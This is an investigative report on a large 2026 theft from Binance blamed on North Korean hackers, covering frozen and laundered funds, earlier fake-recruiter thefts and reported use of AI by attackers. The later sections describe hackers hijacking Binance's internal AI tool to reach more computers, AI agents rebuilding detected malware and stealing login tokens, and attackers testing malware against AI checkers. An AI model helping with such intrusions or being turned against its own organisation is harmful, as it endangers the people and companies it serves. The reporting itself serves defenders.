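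Binance said its frozen total of $2.85 billion could change with market prices and as it checked its records against those of the companies holding the coins. Prices should matter little, because most of the frozen value seems to be in dollar-tracking tokens. About $1.17 billion of it is the USDC that American prosecutors are now trying to forfeit. The thieves took about $2.2 billion in USDT, but even if the rest of the frozen total were all USDT, that would be less than $1.7 billion. They must have sold at least half a billion dollars' worth of USDT before Tether could stop them.

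The Justice Department's total also includes money "returned", a word Binance did not use. The department did not say how much was returned or to whom. A senior official, A. Tysen Duva, said his division had helped to halt "about half" of the theft, though by Binance's figures the share was 45%.

### How the Bybit money compares

Much less of the Bybit money was recoverable. Two months after that theft, the exchange's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said companies had frozen less than 4% of it. The thieves had taken almost entirely ether and tokens tied to ether, so issuers could freeze little of it. At Binance, they took billions in stablecoins, which issuers can freeze. Fast work by Tether, Circle and the Secret Service mattered, but so much could be frozen only because Binance happened to keep so many stablecoins in its hot wallets.

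Even so, the Binance thieves may end up with more than the Bybit theft yielded. The roughly $3.5 billion left unfrozen is more than twice the total stolen from Bybit. According to the sanctions monitors, North Korea turned all the Bybit money into ordinary currency within about seven months. If laundering the Binance money takes as long, it will continue into late spring 2027, though the larger sum could take longer.

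The Bybit thieves exchanged nearly all of their roughly 500,000 ether within about ten days, mostly for bitcoin. The hackers behind the April 2026 KelpDAO theft also moved quickly. By 21 April they had put about $175 million into two new wallets and begun routing it through THORChain and other services, according to Bloomberg's *Hackers Behind $300 Million Crypto Theft Now Laundering Loot* (2026). The Binance thieves held about 584,000 ether, not much more than the Bybit thieves, but had hardly touched it after nine days, so the amount alone can't explain the wait. They may have feared attention or had trouble finding a buyer, or a different launderer may have been in charge.

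Going by Elliptic's valuations, ether fell from about $2,260 in early November to about $1,760 by 20 November, so waiting reduced the value of that holding by nearly $300 million.

### Movements and court cases since mid-November

Between 17 and 20 November, the thieves emptied five of the nine largest ether wallets linked to the theft. They moved about 488,000 ether, worth $860 million, mostly to new addresses in batches of 12,000. They converted only about 39,000 of it, or 8%, into bitcoin through THORChain.

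They also began mixing much more of the bitcoin. CoinLab's *Binance hackers mix 2,310 BTC ($149M) through coinjoins* (2026) reported that at least 2,310 bitcoin, worth $149 million, had gone through CoinJoins since 1 November, about 90% of it in the last four days. Almost all of it went through Kruw, a service that organises these joint transactions for users of the Wasabi wallet without holding their coins. Bitget's hacker had taken a very similar route, through THORChain and then into a Wasabi CoinJoin. This could be because the same launderer handled both thefts, or because few services can handle such sums.

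A CoinJoin hides a large participant less well than a small one. Suppose a transaction pays out 100 equal amounts. An analyst who picks one at random has a 1% chance of finding the thief's money if the thief owns one of them, and a 60% chance if the thief owns 60. In the second case, exchanges might also start to treat all 100 as suspect. By sending so much through one service in four days, the thieves may therefore have hidden less than they hoped, depending on how many other people were using it.

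Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI official, said in early November that about half the money had moved so many times that recovering more would be "incredibly difficult". Much of the stolen money can still be located, but nobody can freeze it. On 20 November, Elliptic could still see $2.35 billion at addresses linked to the theft, including the 18,270 bitcoin taken directly from Binance, which had not moved since the day of the attack.

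Elliptic values the whole theft at $6.43 billion, so the frozen money and the $2.35 billion leave about $1.2 billion unaccounted for. Falling prices explain roughly half of that. The rest includes coins that the thieves have mixed, passed to services or lost in bad trades. Elliptic had seen few signs that anyone had cashed out.

As of 24 November, the court had not ruled in the American forfeiture case (Stone, 2026, *US Moves to Take $1.1B in Frozen USDC From Binance Hackers*). Binance separately obtained an order on 18 November from a court in the Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial zone with its own courts. The order freezes up to $6.5 billion in assets linked to the alleged thieves, though nobody has located or recovered that much. Binance's law firm, Gibson Dunn, called it potentially the largest publicly known order of its kind (Malinga, 2026, *Binance secures order to freeze stolen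 $6.5bn crypto*).

The court also ordered 18 companies, including Circle and the Trump family's World Liberty Financial, to keep stolen tokens frozen, as CoinLab's *Abu Dhabi court* (2026) reported. Without the order, they could have lifted a voluntary freeze at any time.

The order covers about 26,000 addresses, and Binance can add more. It also allows Binance to use the blockchain to notify whoever controls them. *Binance’s Bitcoin Court Orders Test Legal Enforcement* (Thompson, 2026) reports that Binance was doing this with Bitcoin transactions by 2 December. A Bitcoin transaction can carry a short text, so Binance can attach a notice to a tiny payment. The thieves will presumably ignore it, but the payment becomes a permanent part of the address's history, and an exchange that later accepts the coins will find it hard to claim that it didn't know.

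Binance says it had replaced all the missing coins by 13 November, so any money returned to it should reduce its own loss. By 22 November it had not said how much, if any, it had received.

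## Earlier North Korean thefts that began with a fake recruiter or a tampered tool

If TraderTraitor hands stolen coins to hired launderers, its break-ins show its habits better than the money trail does. Binance traced the theft of 29 October to a tampered download and a fake job interview. North Korean hackers had used both tricks before, and victims and governments have described several of those cases in detail.

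### How a fake-recruiter attack works

The hackers choose a company and then look for people who work there. The FBI said in a public warning dated 3 September 2024, *North Korea Aggressively Targeting Crypto Industry with Well-Disguised Social Engineering Attacks*, that the hackers study employees' social media, particularly on job sites, and try to trick dozens of people at a single company. This research is easy because engineers advertise their employer, their skills and often their exact role to attract recruiters, which also lets thieves find people who work on wallet systems.

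Next they build trust, often over a long conversation that a second member of the team may join. According to the FBI, they write fluent or nearly fluent English, know the cryptocurrency business well and tailor the offer to the target's background. Some pose as real people, using photos copied from those people's profiles. Others invent a company and give it a professional website. Many targets avoid the trap. According to *How North Korean hackers are using fake job offers to steal cryptocurrency* (2025), a Reuters investigation carried by The Star, a supposed recruiter discussed a project management role with a man named Humbert and sent him a link to a "brief virtual interview". Humbert grew suspicious and ended the conversation.

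The hackers deliver the malware through the coding test. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied TraderTraitor's tests from February 2024 to February 2025. The hackers posed as recruiters on LinkedIn and sent a harmless PDF job description. Applicants then received a question sheet that linked to a "real project" on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. In one case the project was a program for analysing share prices, and the applicant had to run it.

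That program collected data from three web addresses. Two were Wikipedia pages, and the hackers controlled the third. Their server normally returned an ordinary list of companies and sent malware only to visitors who matched the intended victim, probably judging by their IP address, location and the time. An applicant who read the code would find no malware in it, and a researcher who visited the address later would probably see only the list. The only clue in the code was a function that reads settings files and can also run commands hidden in them. Its documentation warns against using it on untrusted data, but an applicant in a hurry could easily miss the clue.

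On Macs, the malware collected saved passwords, keys for logging in to other computers, and settings for Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Unit 42 thinks the hackers used this data to decide whether the victim was worth more effort. If not, they could shut the malware down, and it left almost no trace because it ran only in memory.

To reach the money, the hackers have to get from that computer into the company's systems. A stolen password is often not enough, because many companies also require a code from the employee's phone. But after an employee signs in, their computer receives a session token so they don't have to sign in again. Anyone who copies the token can use the session without the password or the phone. The hackers used stolen tokens or similar session data to get into the systems of suppliers to DMM Bitcoin, Bybit and KelpDAO.

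Engineers are vulnerable to this because running other people's code is part of their job. The code may run even if they don't start it deliberately. In April 2026, Trend Micro described fake interviews in which the malware started as soon as the applicant opened the project in VS Code, a popular code editor, and clicked to trust it. Programmers see that prompt often. Applicants also want to seem competent and cooperative, and they can't easily ask a colleague to check a test for a job somewhere else.

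### The FBI's warning signs

In its 2024 warning, the FBI listed eight possible signs of a North Korean approach. Binance's account of how the hackers treated Engineer B, the employee they interviewed in September, clearly includes three of them.

| Sign listed by the FBI | Binance's account of Engineer B |
|---|---|
| A request to run code or download an app on a work device | Yes |
| A pre-employment test or debugging exercise that uses unfamiliar code | Yes |
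| An unexpected job offer from a prominent company, or unrealistically high pay | Not reported; the company was fictitious |
| An unsolicited offer of investment | Not reported |
| Insistence on unusual software for a simple task | Not reported |
| A request to run a script to make a video call work | Not reported |
| A request to move the conversation to another messaging app | Yes, the second interview was in a chat app |
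| Unsolicited contact with unexpected links or attachments | Unclear, since the assignment came after two interviews |

The three matches would have been good reasons for Engineer B to stop, but they are much less useful for identifying the hackers, because almost anyone running a fake coding interview would do the same things.

Some of the FBI's advice has held up better than the rest. It suggested confirming a recruiter's identity with a live video call on a different app. Engineer B did speak to the supposed HR representative over live video, and the call seems to have made the hackers more convincing. But the bureau also told people not to take coding tests on company computers, and advised companies holding large amounts of cryptocurrency to block all programs except those on an approved list. The FBI had recommended both precautions two years earlier, and either could have stopped the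 malicious assignment.

### Ronin, March 2022

Ronin is a blockchain that the Vietnamese company Sky Mavis built for its game Axie Infinity. On 23 March 2022, hackers took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC from the bridge connecting it to Ethereum, according to Ronin's *Back to Building*. The coins were worth about $624 million.

Nine computers called validators approved transfers, and each withdrawal needed signatures from five of them. The Block reported that a Sky Mavis engineer had received a fake job offer as a PDF containing spyware, which let the hackers take over four validators. They got the fifth signature through Axie DAO, an organisation connected with the game. ITPro's *Cyber attackers' NFT blockchain heist nets hundreds of millions in stolen cryptocurrency* explained that Axie DAO had let Sky Mavis use its validator the previous November, and nobody had withdrawn the permission.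 Sky Mavis took six days to notice the theft.

Sky Mavis said that its employees were under constant "spear-phishing attacks", meaning deceptive messages written for a particular person, and that one employee had been compromised. It did not mention a recruiter. The story of the job offer comes from journalists, though it is consistent with the company's account.

The FBI blamed the Lazarus Group for the Ronin theft within weeks, and Fortune (2022) covered the attribution on 15 April. The name TraderTraitor was not yet public, but analysts have since counted Ronin among TraderTraitor's thefts, as in the *DPRK Crypto Threats Report*, a 2026 industry survey.

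### DMM Bitcoin, May 2024

The DMM Bitcoin theft is the clearest official example of a theft that began with a fake recruiter. American and Japanese agencies said that someone posing as a recruiter on LinkedIn contacted an employee of Ginco, which supplied the exchange's wallet software. The employee had access to Ginco's wallet management system and copied the recruiter's malicious test to a personal GitHub page.

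The hackers waited until mid-May, then used the employee's session cookie to get into Ginco's unencrypted internal communications. The Hacker News quotes the agencies as saying that the hackers "likely" used this access to alter a genuine transaction request from a DMM employee. The exchange lost 4,502.9 bitcoin. Even after seven months, the agencies were not certain how the hackers had moved the money.

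### Bybit, February 2025

Bybit's thieves also gained access through a wallet supplier, but officials have not reported that a recruiter was involved. Bybit used software from Safe{Wallet} that required several employees to approve each large transfer. According to the *DPRK Crypto Threats Report*, the hackers compromised a Safe developer's computer on 4 February 2025, and investigators later found malicious files for Docker, a tool that runs programs in containers, in the developer's downloads folder.

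The hackers stole session tokens that got them past the extra login checks on Safe's Amazon cloud account, then changed the web page that Bybit's staff used to review transfers. On 21 February the staff approved what looked like a routine payment but was actually a transfer to the hackers.

The developer may well have downloaded the files as part of a coding test. Unit 42's list of servers behind TraderTraitor's fake tests includes one first seen on 3 February 2025, the day before the developer's computer was compromised, and last seen on 20 February, the day before the theft. The timing is suggestive, but the hackers were also running other servers for fake tests at the time and could have used this one against someone else.

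### KelpDAO, April 2026

The theft from KelpDAO is the best documented of the four because the supplier the hackers broke into published its investigation a month later. KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token backed by ether, and used a messaging system from LayerZero Labs to move it between blockchains. When someone sends rsETH to Ethereum, a verifier checks that the transfer happened on the other blockchain and signs a message confirming it. KelpDAO's software on Ethereum then releases the tokens.

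According to LayerZero Labs' *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026), the attack began on 6 March, when hackers tricked one of the company's developers into downloading a project from GitHub. The project included a fake add-on for Terraform, a tool for managing cloud servers, which probably installed malware when the developer set the project up. This step took seven and a half minutes, and the security software on the developer's Mac did not react.

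LayerZero Labs says the hackers "socially engineered" the developer but does not mention a recruiter. The project's name contained the words "candidate-repo" (a repo, or repository, is a folder of code). A fake job test is the most natural explanation, though the company has not confirmed it.

From 30 March, the hackers used the developer's session keys to explore LayerZero Labs' cloud systems. They altered the servers that supplied its verifier with data from the other blockchain, so that the servers sent false data to the verifier but correct data to the company's monitoring tools. On 18 April they flooded an outside data provider with traffic, which left the verifier relying on the altered servers. The verifier then signed a message about a transfer that never happened, and KelpDAO's software released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million.

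A second, independent verifier would probably have refused to sign. LayerZero Labs says KelpDAO had switched from two verifiers to one, while Kelp says LayerZero had approved the arrangement, according to The Defiant's *LayerZero's Incident Report Says Kelp Downgraded*. This dispute over blame for the loss doesn't affect the account of the break-in.

A day after the KelpDAO theft, LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026) tentatively blamed TraderTraitor. The security companies Mandiant and CrowdStrike then examined the malware and affected systems. By May they had high confidence that the hackers were North Korean, but only medium confidence that they were TraderTraitor. LayerZero Labs omitted these confidence levels from the summary of its report and wrote simply that both companies blame TraderTraitor.

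Two independent researchers went further than the companies by tracing the attackers' starting funds back through a mixer to addresses linked to earlier payments for TraderTraitor's servers. The Binance attackers also took their starting funds from a mixer, so somebody could try the same analysis on that theft.

The KelpDAO investigation suggests how hard it is to name a particular group. Two leading security companies had a month and several malware samples but reached only medium confidence. The FBI named TraderTraitor two days after the Binance theft, which makes its unpublished reasons more important.

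### The 57 attempts on Binance

Binance says it stopped 57 suspected North Korean attempts in 2026, which is about one every five days up to its report of 3 November. It lists fake interviews, tampered developer tools, compromised software packages and browser extensions, fake video-conferencing apps, and attempts to steal passwords. It doesn't say how many attempts used each method, or which North Korean groups it suspected.

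Some of the coverage was less cautious than Binance. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) described the cases as attempts "by North Korean actors", without the word "suspected". It is also unclear whether Binance counts the June infection of Engineer A's computer among these cases. Its staff caught the infection, and its list includes a tampered tool, but they evidently didn't stop the hackers from learning about his colleagues.

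Binance's count of North Korean attempts would be better evidence about the October theft if it had also counted attempts by everyone else. If it had stopped 570 attacks by ordinary criminals in the same period, for example, North Korea would account for only one attempt in eleven. Most of those criminals could never have reached the signing service, so North Korea's share of the serious attempts would be higher, but nobody outside Binance can work out by how much.

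### Contagious Interview and the false IT workers

Several North Korean groups use fake interviews and are easy to confuse. The best-known campaign is Contagious Interview, and some companies call the hackers behind it Famous Chollima. Like TraderTraitor, they send programmers coding tests containing malware, but Unit 42 found no operational overlap between the two groups. It wrote that using LinkedIn and GitHub in this way was "not unique".

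The two differ mainly in whom they target and what they want. TraderTraitor picks senior technical staff at particular companies and puts them through several rounds of interviews. Contagious Interview targets a broader range of people. Elastic Security Labs found one of its campaigns after someone posted a fake job and coding challenge in Elastic's own public chat group. The malware took passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and files from anyone who ran the project. Attackers can profit from this even if the victim's employer has nothing worth stealing.

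While investigating the Bybit theft, the security company Silent Push found servers belonging to Contagious Interview, which had also targeted Bybit. It later found a list of companies that the group seemed to be impersonating, including Binance and Chainalysis. Programmers looking for jobs at Binance could therefore have been contacted by fake Binance recruiters around the time that Binance's own engineers were meeting recruiters who falsely claimed to represent other companies.

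On 3 November, Chainalysis said the Binance hackers had perfected the fake interview in dozens of smaller attacks. *DPRK Fake Interview Scheme Behind Binance Hack* (2026), Basis Desk's AI-written summary of the Chainalysis post, puts the total taken in those attacks at more than $14.3 million over 18 months. With at least two dozen attacks, the average would be under $600,000, which is closer to the usual size of Contagious Interview's thefts than of TraderTraitor's.

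The summary also mentions a rise in "blockchain dead drops", in which the hackers store instructions for their malware on a public blockchain, where the police can't take them down. In October 2025, Google found Contagious Interview using this technique, the first documented use by a state-backed group. Some of the smaller attacks may therefore have been Contagious Interview's. If so, they would show that North Korean hackers in general had become good at fake interviews, but not that TraderTraitor had practised on those victims before robbing Binance.

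North Korea also uses fake IT workers, who apply for jobs instead of offering them. The exchange Kraken recognised one such applicant, who called himself Smith and claimed a degree from New York University and 11 years' experience. Kraken's security chief, Nick Percoco, let the application proceed to study the man's methods. Fortune (2025) reported that Smith took a technical test but then failed a get-to-know-you interview on Halloween, answering hardly any of the questions.

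Most of these workers earn salaries for the state, which total about $600 million a year according to UN figures cited by Basis Desk. Some also steal from their employers or pass information to hackers. The United States, Japan and the Republic of Korea treat them as an insider threat, separate from hackers who break in from outside. Binance has not reported any fake employee, and the theft it describes could have happened without one, because the hackers could have learned from Engineer A's computer who worked on the wallets.

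North Korean hackers used different approaches in two other cases from 2026. In June, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *North Korean phishing scheme targets hundreds of workers* that another group, UNK_DeadDrop, had begun luring developers with fake jobs. The April theft of about $285 million from Drift took much longer to prepare. According to the *DPRK Crypto Threats Report*, a group called AppleJeus spent six months on it, using intermediaries who were not North Korean. They went to conferences, befriended people who worked on Drift and deposited millions of dollars of real money.

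### How closely the Binance theft matches

| Theft | Lure | First computer | Step to the money | Who attributed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin, 2022 | Job offer in a PDF, according to The Block | Sky Mavis engineer's | Control of five of nine validators | FBI, to the Lazarus Group |
| DMM Bitcoin, 2024 | LinkedIn recruiter and coding test | Ginco employee's | Altered transaction request | FBI, DC3 and Japanese police |
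| Bybit, 2025 | Malicious Docker files; no recruiter confirmed | Safe{Wallet} developer's | Altered web page for approving transfers | FBI |
| KelpDAO, 2026 | Malicious project, probably a job test | LayerZero Labs developer's | False data sent to a verifier | Mandiant, CrowdStrike and the FBI |
| Binance, 2026 | Tampered Homebrew, then interviews and a coding test | Engineer A's in June, Engineer B's in the autumn | Unauthorised use of the signing service | TRM Labs, Chainalysis and the FBI |

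The similarities go beyond the fake interview. In every theft since Ronin, the hackers got fraudulent transfers approved without stealing the keys that sign them. They used stolen session data or tokens to get from an engineer's computer to more important systems. They were also patient. The theft came 17 days after the first known infection in the Bybit case and about six weeks after it in the KelpDAO case. In the DMM Bitcoin case, it came about two months after the recruiter's message, and at Binance, four to eight weeks after the first contact with Engineer B.

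The malware most closely matches the malware in the KelpDAO case. In both cases, the malicious code ran while the developer was setting up the project, was disguised as part of a normal development tool and got past the computer's security software. But any attacker who wants a programmer to run malware without noticing would have reason to use these methods, and victims of Contagious Interview have also infected their computers while installing a project.

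The tampered copy of Homebrew fits the earlier thefts less well. A poisoned developer tool would be in character for TraderTraitor, which Unit 42 says has spread malware through fake trading apps, public code packages and attacks on software suppliers. But an advertisement in search results is unusual for a group that chooses its victims so carefully. The hackers also attacked Binance directly, whereas in the DMM Bitcoin, Bybit and KelpDAO cases they went through another company.

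An imitator could have learned much of the method from public reports. The American and Japanese agencies described the approach to Ginco's employee in 2024, Unit 42 explained the fake coding tests in technical detail in 2025, and LayerZero Labs published the names of its attackers' files in May 2026. Ordinary criminals could also conduct the interviews, since investment scammers routinely spend months winning a victim's trust for far smaller sums. The next steps would be harder to copy. The Binance hackers found a way from an engineer's laptop to the signing service of the world's largest exchange and prepared a smart contract to exploit it.

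The known users of fake coding tests in these cases are all North Korean, so the resemblance is decent evidence for North Korea. It is weaker evidence for TraderTraitor, because at least three North Korean groups use fake jobs to infect developers. As with large thefts in general, the reasoning could also be circular, since investigators may attribute a fake coding test to North Korea simply because the country is known for them.

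The malware from Engineer B's computer could help identify the attackers if Binance published it. LayerZero Labs published digital fingerprints of the malware used against it and the addresses of the servers that malware contacted. Code shared between the two cases would be much stronger evidence than another fake interview. If security companies found none, TraderTraitor could still be responsible, because North Korean hackers rarely use the same tools twice, according to the *DPRK Crypto Threats Report*.

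## North Korean hackers' reported use of AI

News reports linked AI to the Binance theft before there was any public evidence that the hackers had used it. The Korea Daily's *AI hacking* (2026) appeared on 1 November, two days before Binance disclosed that the hackers had abused one of its AI tools. A day later, Constantin (2026), in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, relayed a Bloomberg report that security experts suspected the hackers were using AI. Despite the headline, Constantin wrote that nobody had confirmed this.

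Headlines about hackers' use of AI can conflate three things. Hackers can use AI themselves, for example to write malware. They can use the name of an AI product as bait, so that people looking for it install malware instead. Or they can take over an AI tool that the victim uses. Only the hackers' own use of AI would make them more capable than they were before, since any popular program can serve as bait and a hijacked tool can help an intruder who knows little about AI.

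### How investigators can tell

AI companies have the best view of how hackers use AI because they can see what people type into their models, but each company sees only its own product. Security companies study the malware and messages that hackers leave behind. According to *Inside Lazarus*, a study by Hutchins (2026) for the security company Expel, code from an AI model often has long, formal comments in perfect English, and sometimes emojis, which people writing malware by hand rarely include. Hackers can easily remove these, so code without them could still have come from a model.

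When investigators have neither prompts nor code, they judge whether hackers used AI by how sophisticated the attack seems and how hard the target would have been to find. Researchers interviewed for *Hackers armed with AI stoke fears for $130 billion crypto sector*, a May 2026 Bloomberg story in the Miami Herald, said this "isn't an exact science".

### Researching targets and writing to them

Google can see when known hackers use its AI model, Gemini. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that UNC2970, a North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters, had used Gemini to profile possible targets. The hackers looked up defence and cybersecurity companies and collected details of technical jobs and salaries. Most of this information can be found on job sites, so AI mainly saved the hackers time. The Binance hackers could get better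 information from Engineer A's infected computer.

The best example of AI-written messages involves Kimsuky, a North Korean group better known for espionage. According to The Block's *North Korea's Kimsuky integrates AI into cyberattacks targeting crypto and finance* (2026), the South Korean security company Genians found that Kimsuky had set up three systems that run language models offline on its own computers and can look up passages in its files before answering. Genians also found that the group was using AI to write phishing documents about digital assets, investment strategies and financial technology, where clumsy writing would put off expert readers.

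Hackers who run a model on their own computers don't need an account with an AI company, so no company can read their prompts or ban them. AI companies' reports therefore probably miss some of North Korean groups' use of AI.

### Inventing applicants, recruiters and companies

Anthropic (2025) found that North Korean operatives had used its AI model, Claude, to create elaborate false identities and get remote jobs at Fortune 500 technology companies. They also used Claude to keep those jobs, which suggests that it was making up for skills they lacked as well as improving their applications. If so, North Korea could fill more jobs with less qualified people.

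The number of fake applicants seems to be rising fast. Vijay Balasubramaniyan, chief executive of Pindrop Security, said that North Koreans accounted for one in 343 applications to Pindrop's customers last year and one in 47 this year (Sabin, 2026, *How North Korea perfected the crypto heist*). That is a sevenfold increase, though some of it may come from better detection. Pindrop sells technology for spotting fake voices and video, so it has an interest in the problem looking large.

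Hutchins documented front companies set up to attract cryptocurrency developers by a group that Expel calls HexagonalRodent. The group is probably part of Famous Chollima, the hackers behind the Contagious Interview campaign. The hackers used AI to build websites and make portraits of invented executives, and they gave those executives LinkedIn accounts. They also registered one company in Mexico. After applicants sent their CVs through a company's website, one of the hackers replied from a company email address with a coding test containing malware. Hutchins tied one of the companies to the group because its website was on the same server that the group used to control its malware.

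A single job applicant who becomes suspicious can expose a front company and waste the work that went into it. With AI, replacing the company takes less work. Front companies can also claim to work in AI. A website called AI Health Chains, built with an AI design tool, distributed the same kinds of malware to job applicants.

### Faking faces on video calls

*UNC1069 Targets Cryptocurrency Sector with New Tooling and AI-Enabled Social Engineering* (Inman and Hernandez, 2026) describes a break-in investigated by Google's security company Mandiant. The North Korean group UNC1069 took over a cryptocurrency executive's Telegram account and used it to get to know the victim. The group then sent the victim an invitation to a fake Zoom meeting hosted on its own server.

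The victim reported seeing the chief executive of another cryptocurrency company in what appeared to be a deepfake, an AI-made video of a real person. The hackers then pretended there was a problem with the sound and gave the victim a list of commands to fix it, one of which downloaded malware.

Mandiant found evidence of seven malware families on the computer but no forensic proof that AI had made the video. A recording of the real chief executive might have looked much the same, especially in a call where the sound supposedly didn't work. Either way, the video only had to keep the victim in the meeting until they ran the commands.

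The evidence for AI-altered pictures is firmer. Mandiant knows that UNC1069 has edited images or videos with AI. Inman and Hernandez cite the security company Kaspersky's finding that BlueNoroff, which overlaps with UNC1069, altered images with OpenAI's GPT-4o. There is less evidence for voices. Sabin reports that AI audio and video tools have helped North Korea's fake IT workers, but doesn't describe a particular call.

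### Writing malware

HexagonalRodent also provides the best evidence of AI-written malware, because the hackers accidentally leaked some of their prompts. Hutchins found two new tools that the group had made entirely with AI, including a control panel for a program that records what a victim types.

Hutchins says the group uses AI heavily, including ChatGPT and the coding program Cursor. OpenAI checked the accounts and described "limited ChatGPT usage rather than sustained or broad malware development activity". It said the hackers had mostly asked about subjects with legitimate uses, such as password recovery, and that its models had refused or redirected more openly malicious requests. Both descriptions could be right if the hackers did most of their programming in Cursor. Cursor blocked the user after Expel reported the abuse.

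The hackers also asked AI models to look for malware in their own coding tests. Some targets had started having AI check a test before running it, and the best models often found the malware easily. Several of those targets then publicly exposed the fake recruiters. By running the same check first, the hackers could presumably see what they needed to hide better.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) covers an earlier case in which North Korean hackers opened Claude accounts, probably to improve the same families of malware. Hutchins writes that Anthropic already knew about the hackers and banned them before they had sent any prompts.

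Hutchins had not expected AI to help unskilled malware writers much, because models learn from published techniques, which security software is most likely to recognise. The HexagonalRodent case partly changed his mind, because the group attacks individuals, and most personal computers have no such software. The group's malware also got past good security software on several company computers. Hutchins attributes this mainly to the malware being written in programming languages that developers use all day, which made it look like ordinary work.

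### Automating attacks

In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that the North Korean group APT45 had sent an AI model thousands of repetitive prompts to work through known software flaws and check whether sample attack code for them worked. Google thinks managing such a large collection of attacks would be impractical without AI. To use the attacks, a group still has to find a victim with one of the flaws.

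The clearest examples of AI carrying out the later steps of an attack involve hackers other than North Korea's. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents monitored its malware and rebuilt it whenever a security product detected it. In a criminal operation, AI agents did nearly all the work of stealing login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. TrendAI's *APT Activity Roundup 2026* (2026) also mentions an AI agent that explored a network and moved through it on its own, but its summary says only that North Korean groups have used commercial AI. North Korean hackers could have used AI for these later steps by October, since others already had.

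None of the groups in these cases is TraderTraitor. Hutchins contrasts HexagonalRodent, which takes what it finds on individual computers, with TraderTraitor, which breaks into the networks of large exchanges. Inman and Hernandez note that UNC1069 had less impact on cryptocurrency thefts in 2025 than UNC4899, Mandiant's name for TraderTraitor. These cases make it likely that TraderTraitor has access to the same tools, but they don't show what it does with them.

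### The part AI played at Binance

The hackers used an AI coding tool as bait in June, and Engineer A was looking for it when he installed the tampered copy of Homebrew. Landymore (2026) emphasizes this in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*. Vibe coding means having an AI model write software from a plain description, but the malware arrived with the installer, before the engineer could have used the new tool to write anything. The hackers could have advertised any other program that wallet engineers wanted.

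The hackers' clearest use of AI was in October, when they used one of Binance's internal AI tools to get from one engineer's computer to two more. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that this was the first large incident to draw public attention to what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools. That claim is debatable, because Google had described hackers trying to get from compromised AI software into companies' wider networks in May. In September, Anthropic described criminals who stole a company's access key for AI models and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The Binance theft does involve far more money.

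There is no public evidence that the hackers used AI-made video, text or code in the fake interviews. Landymore speculated that AI might have made the personal photos and videos on the recruiter's social media account. Constantin described a video call with the supposed chief executive, which would resemble the deepfake in the Mandiant case. But Muncaster and Landymore, who both worked from Binance's report, described that interview as a text chat. The live video call was with the supposed human resources representative.

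An invented employee doesn't require a deepfake, because nobody knows what that person should look like. One of the hackers, or someone they hired, could have appeared on camera. AI could have disguised the person's face or voice, and a language model could easily have written the second interview. But North Korean hackers were already fooling engineers with job offers when they robbed Ronin in early 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

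The lack of evidence that the hackers used AI is only a weak sign that they didn't, since they wiped many of their tools and nobody outside the investigation seems to have examined the malware. If they used a commercial model, the company that runs it may still have their prompts. Engineer B's chat messages would probably be less useful, because fluent English could come from a person or a model.

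The speed of the theft has also encouraged talk of AI. Eric Jardine, head of research at Chainalysis, told Sabin that the transactions came too fast for a person to have approved them and "had to have been done by a computer." That computer could have been running an ordinary script. Elliptic thought that automation with human oversight, not an AI agent, was handling the laundering.

The hackers probably used some AI, since many North Korean groups do and it is common in programming. But apart from the hijacked tool, nothing in Binance's account of the theft would have required it.

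### Does AI explain the larger thefts?

Nick Carlsen, a former FBI analyst who investigates North Korean thefts at TRM Labs, thinks AI has made a large difference. In May he said he strongly suspected North Koreans had used it to plan the April thefts from Drift and KelpDAO, because "this is all stuff North Korea never used to do". After the Binance theft, he told Bloomberg that TraderTraitor's recent techniques pointed to extensive AI use, according to EconoTimes' *AI Helps North Korean Hackers Target High-Value Crypto Firms* (2026). Park Seong-su of the security company Zscaler said AI can reduce the skill and time an attack takes.

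TraderTraitor's size might support this view. Experts estimate that the group has only about a dozen members, according to Bloomberg, so AI's help would be valuable. But hackers can also learn new methods from experience or hire people who know them. One of the new elements in the April thefts was meeting targets in person, which AI can't do for them. GRIP's *Long cons, fake assets, and false data* calls these meetings unprecedented.

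Segal considers the deception in the Binance theft familiar, apart from the hijacked tool. OpenAI similarly saw no new capabilities in what the HexagonalRodent hackers got from ChatGPT. However, a model can make familiar methods easier to repeat without making them more sophisticated.

If AI is speeding up North Korea's hackers, the number of thefts should be rising. The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* attributes 79 of the 656 security incidents in 2025 to North Korean hackers. It also cites independent researcher Taylor Monahan's count of 263 North Korean incidents from 2016 to early 2026. If the two counts are comparable, nearly a third of those incidents took place in 2025. The counts may not be comparable, and people have also become better at noticing small thefts. Even so, this is the best support in the figures for the view that AI has raised the pace, and it is consistent with Hutchins's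 observation of a group attacking thousands of developers.

The sums stolen are much less informative. *North Korean operatives stole $2 billion last year* (Gerut, 2026) reports that North Korean hackers took $2.06 billion in 2025, including $1.46 billion from Bybit. The other 78 thefts averaged less than $8 million each. Ari Redbord of TRM called the Binance theft "an inflection point" and said North Korea had taken about as much in one evening as in the previous six years. The comparison is roughly right, but one theft can't establish a trend. Once the hackers could use the signing service, the amount they took depended largely on how much Binance kept in its hot wallets, which AI did not affect.

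HexagonalRodent, the group with the best-documented use of AI, has had access to far less money than Binance lost. In the first three months of 2026, it collected details of 26,584 cryptocurrency wallets from 2,726 developers' computers. The wallets held up to $12 million in total, or about $4,400 per computer, while Binance lost more than 500 times that total. The hackers probably couldn't empty many of the wallets, because a separate security device protected the keys.

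AI may be helping other thieves more. The number of attacks on DeFi platforms reached a record in April, nearly double the March figure, and most were small. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that AI could have carried out more than half of that year's blockchain attacks without human help. In April, two engineers at the investment firm a16z found that their AI always identified the flaw in a platform's software but could not fully work out how to profit from it. Newer models are much better at this. But these experiments tested attacks on public software, which a model can read in full, whereas the Binance hackers had to deceive an engineer and find their way through private systems.

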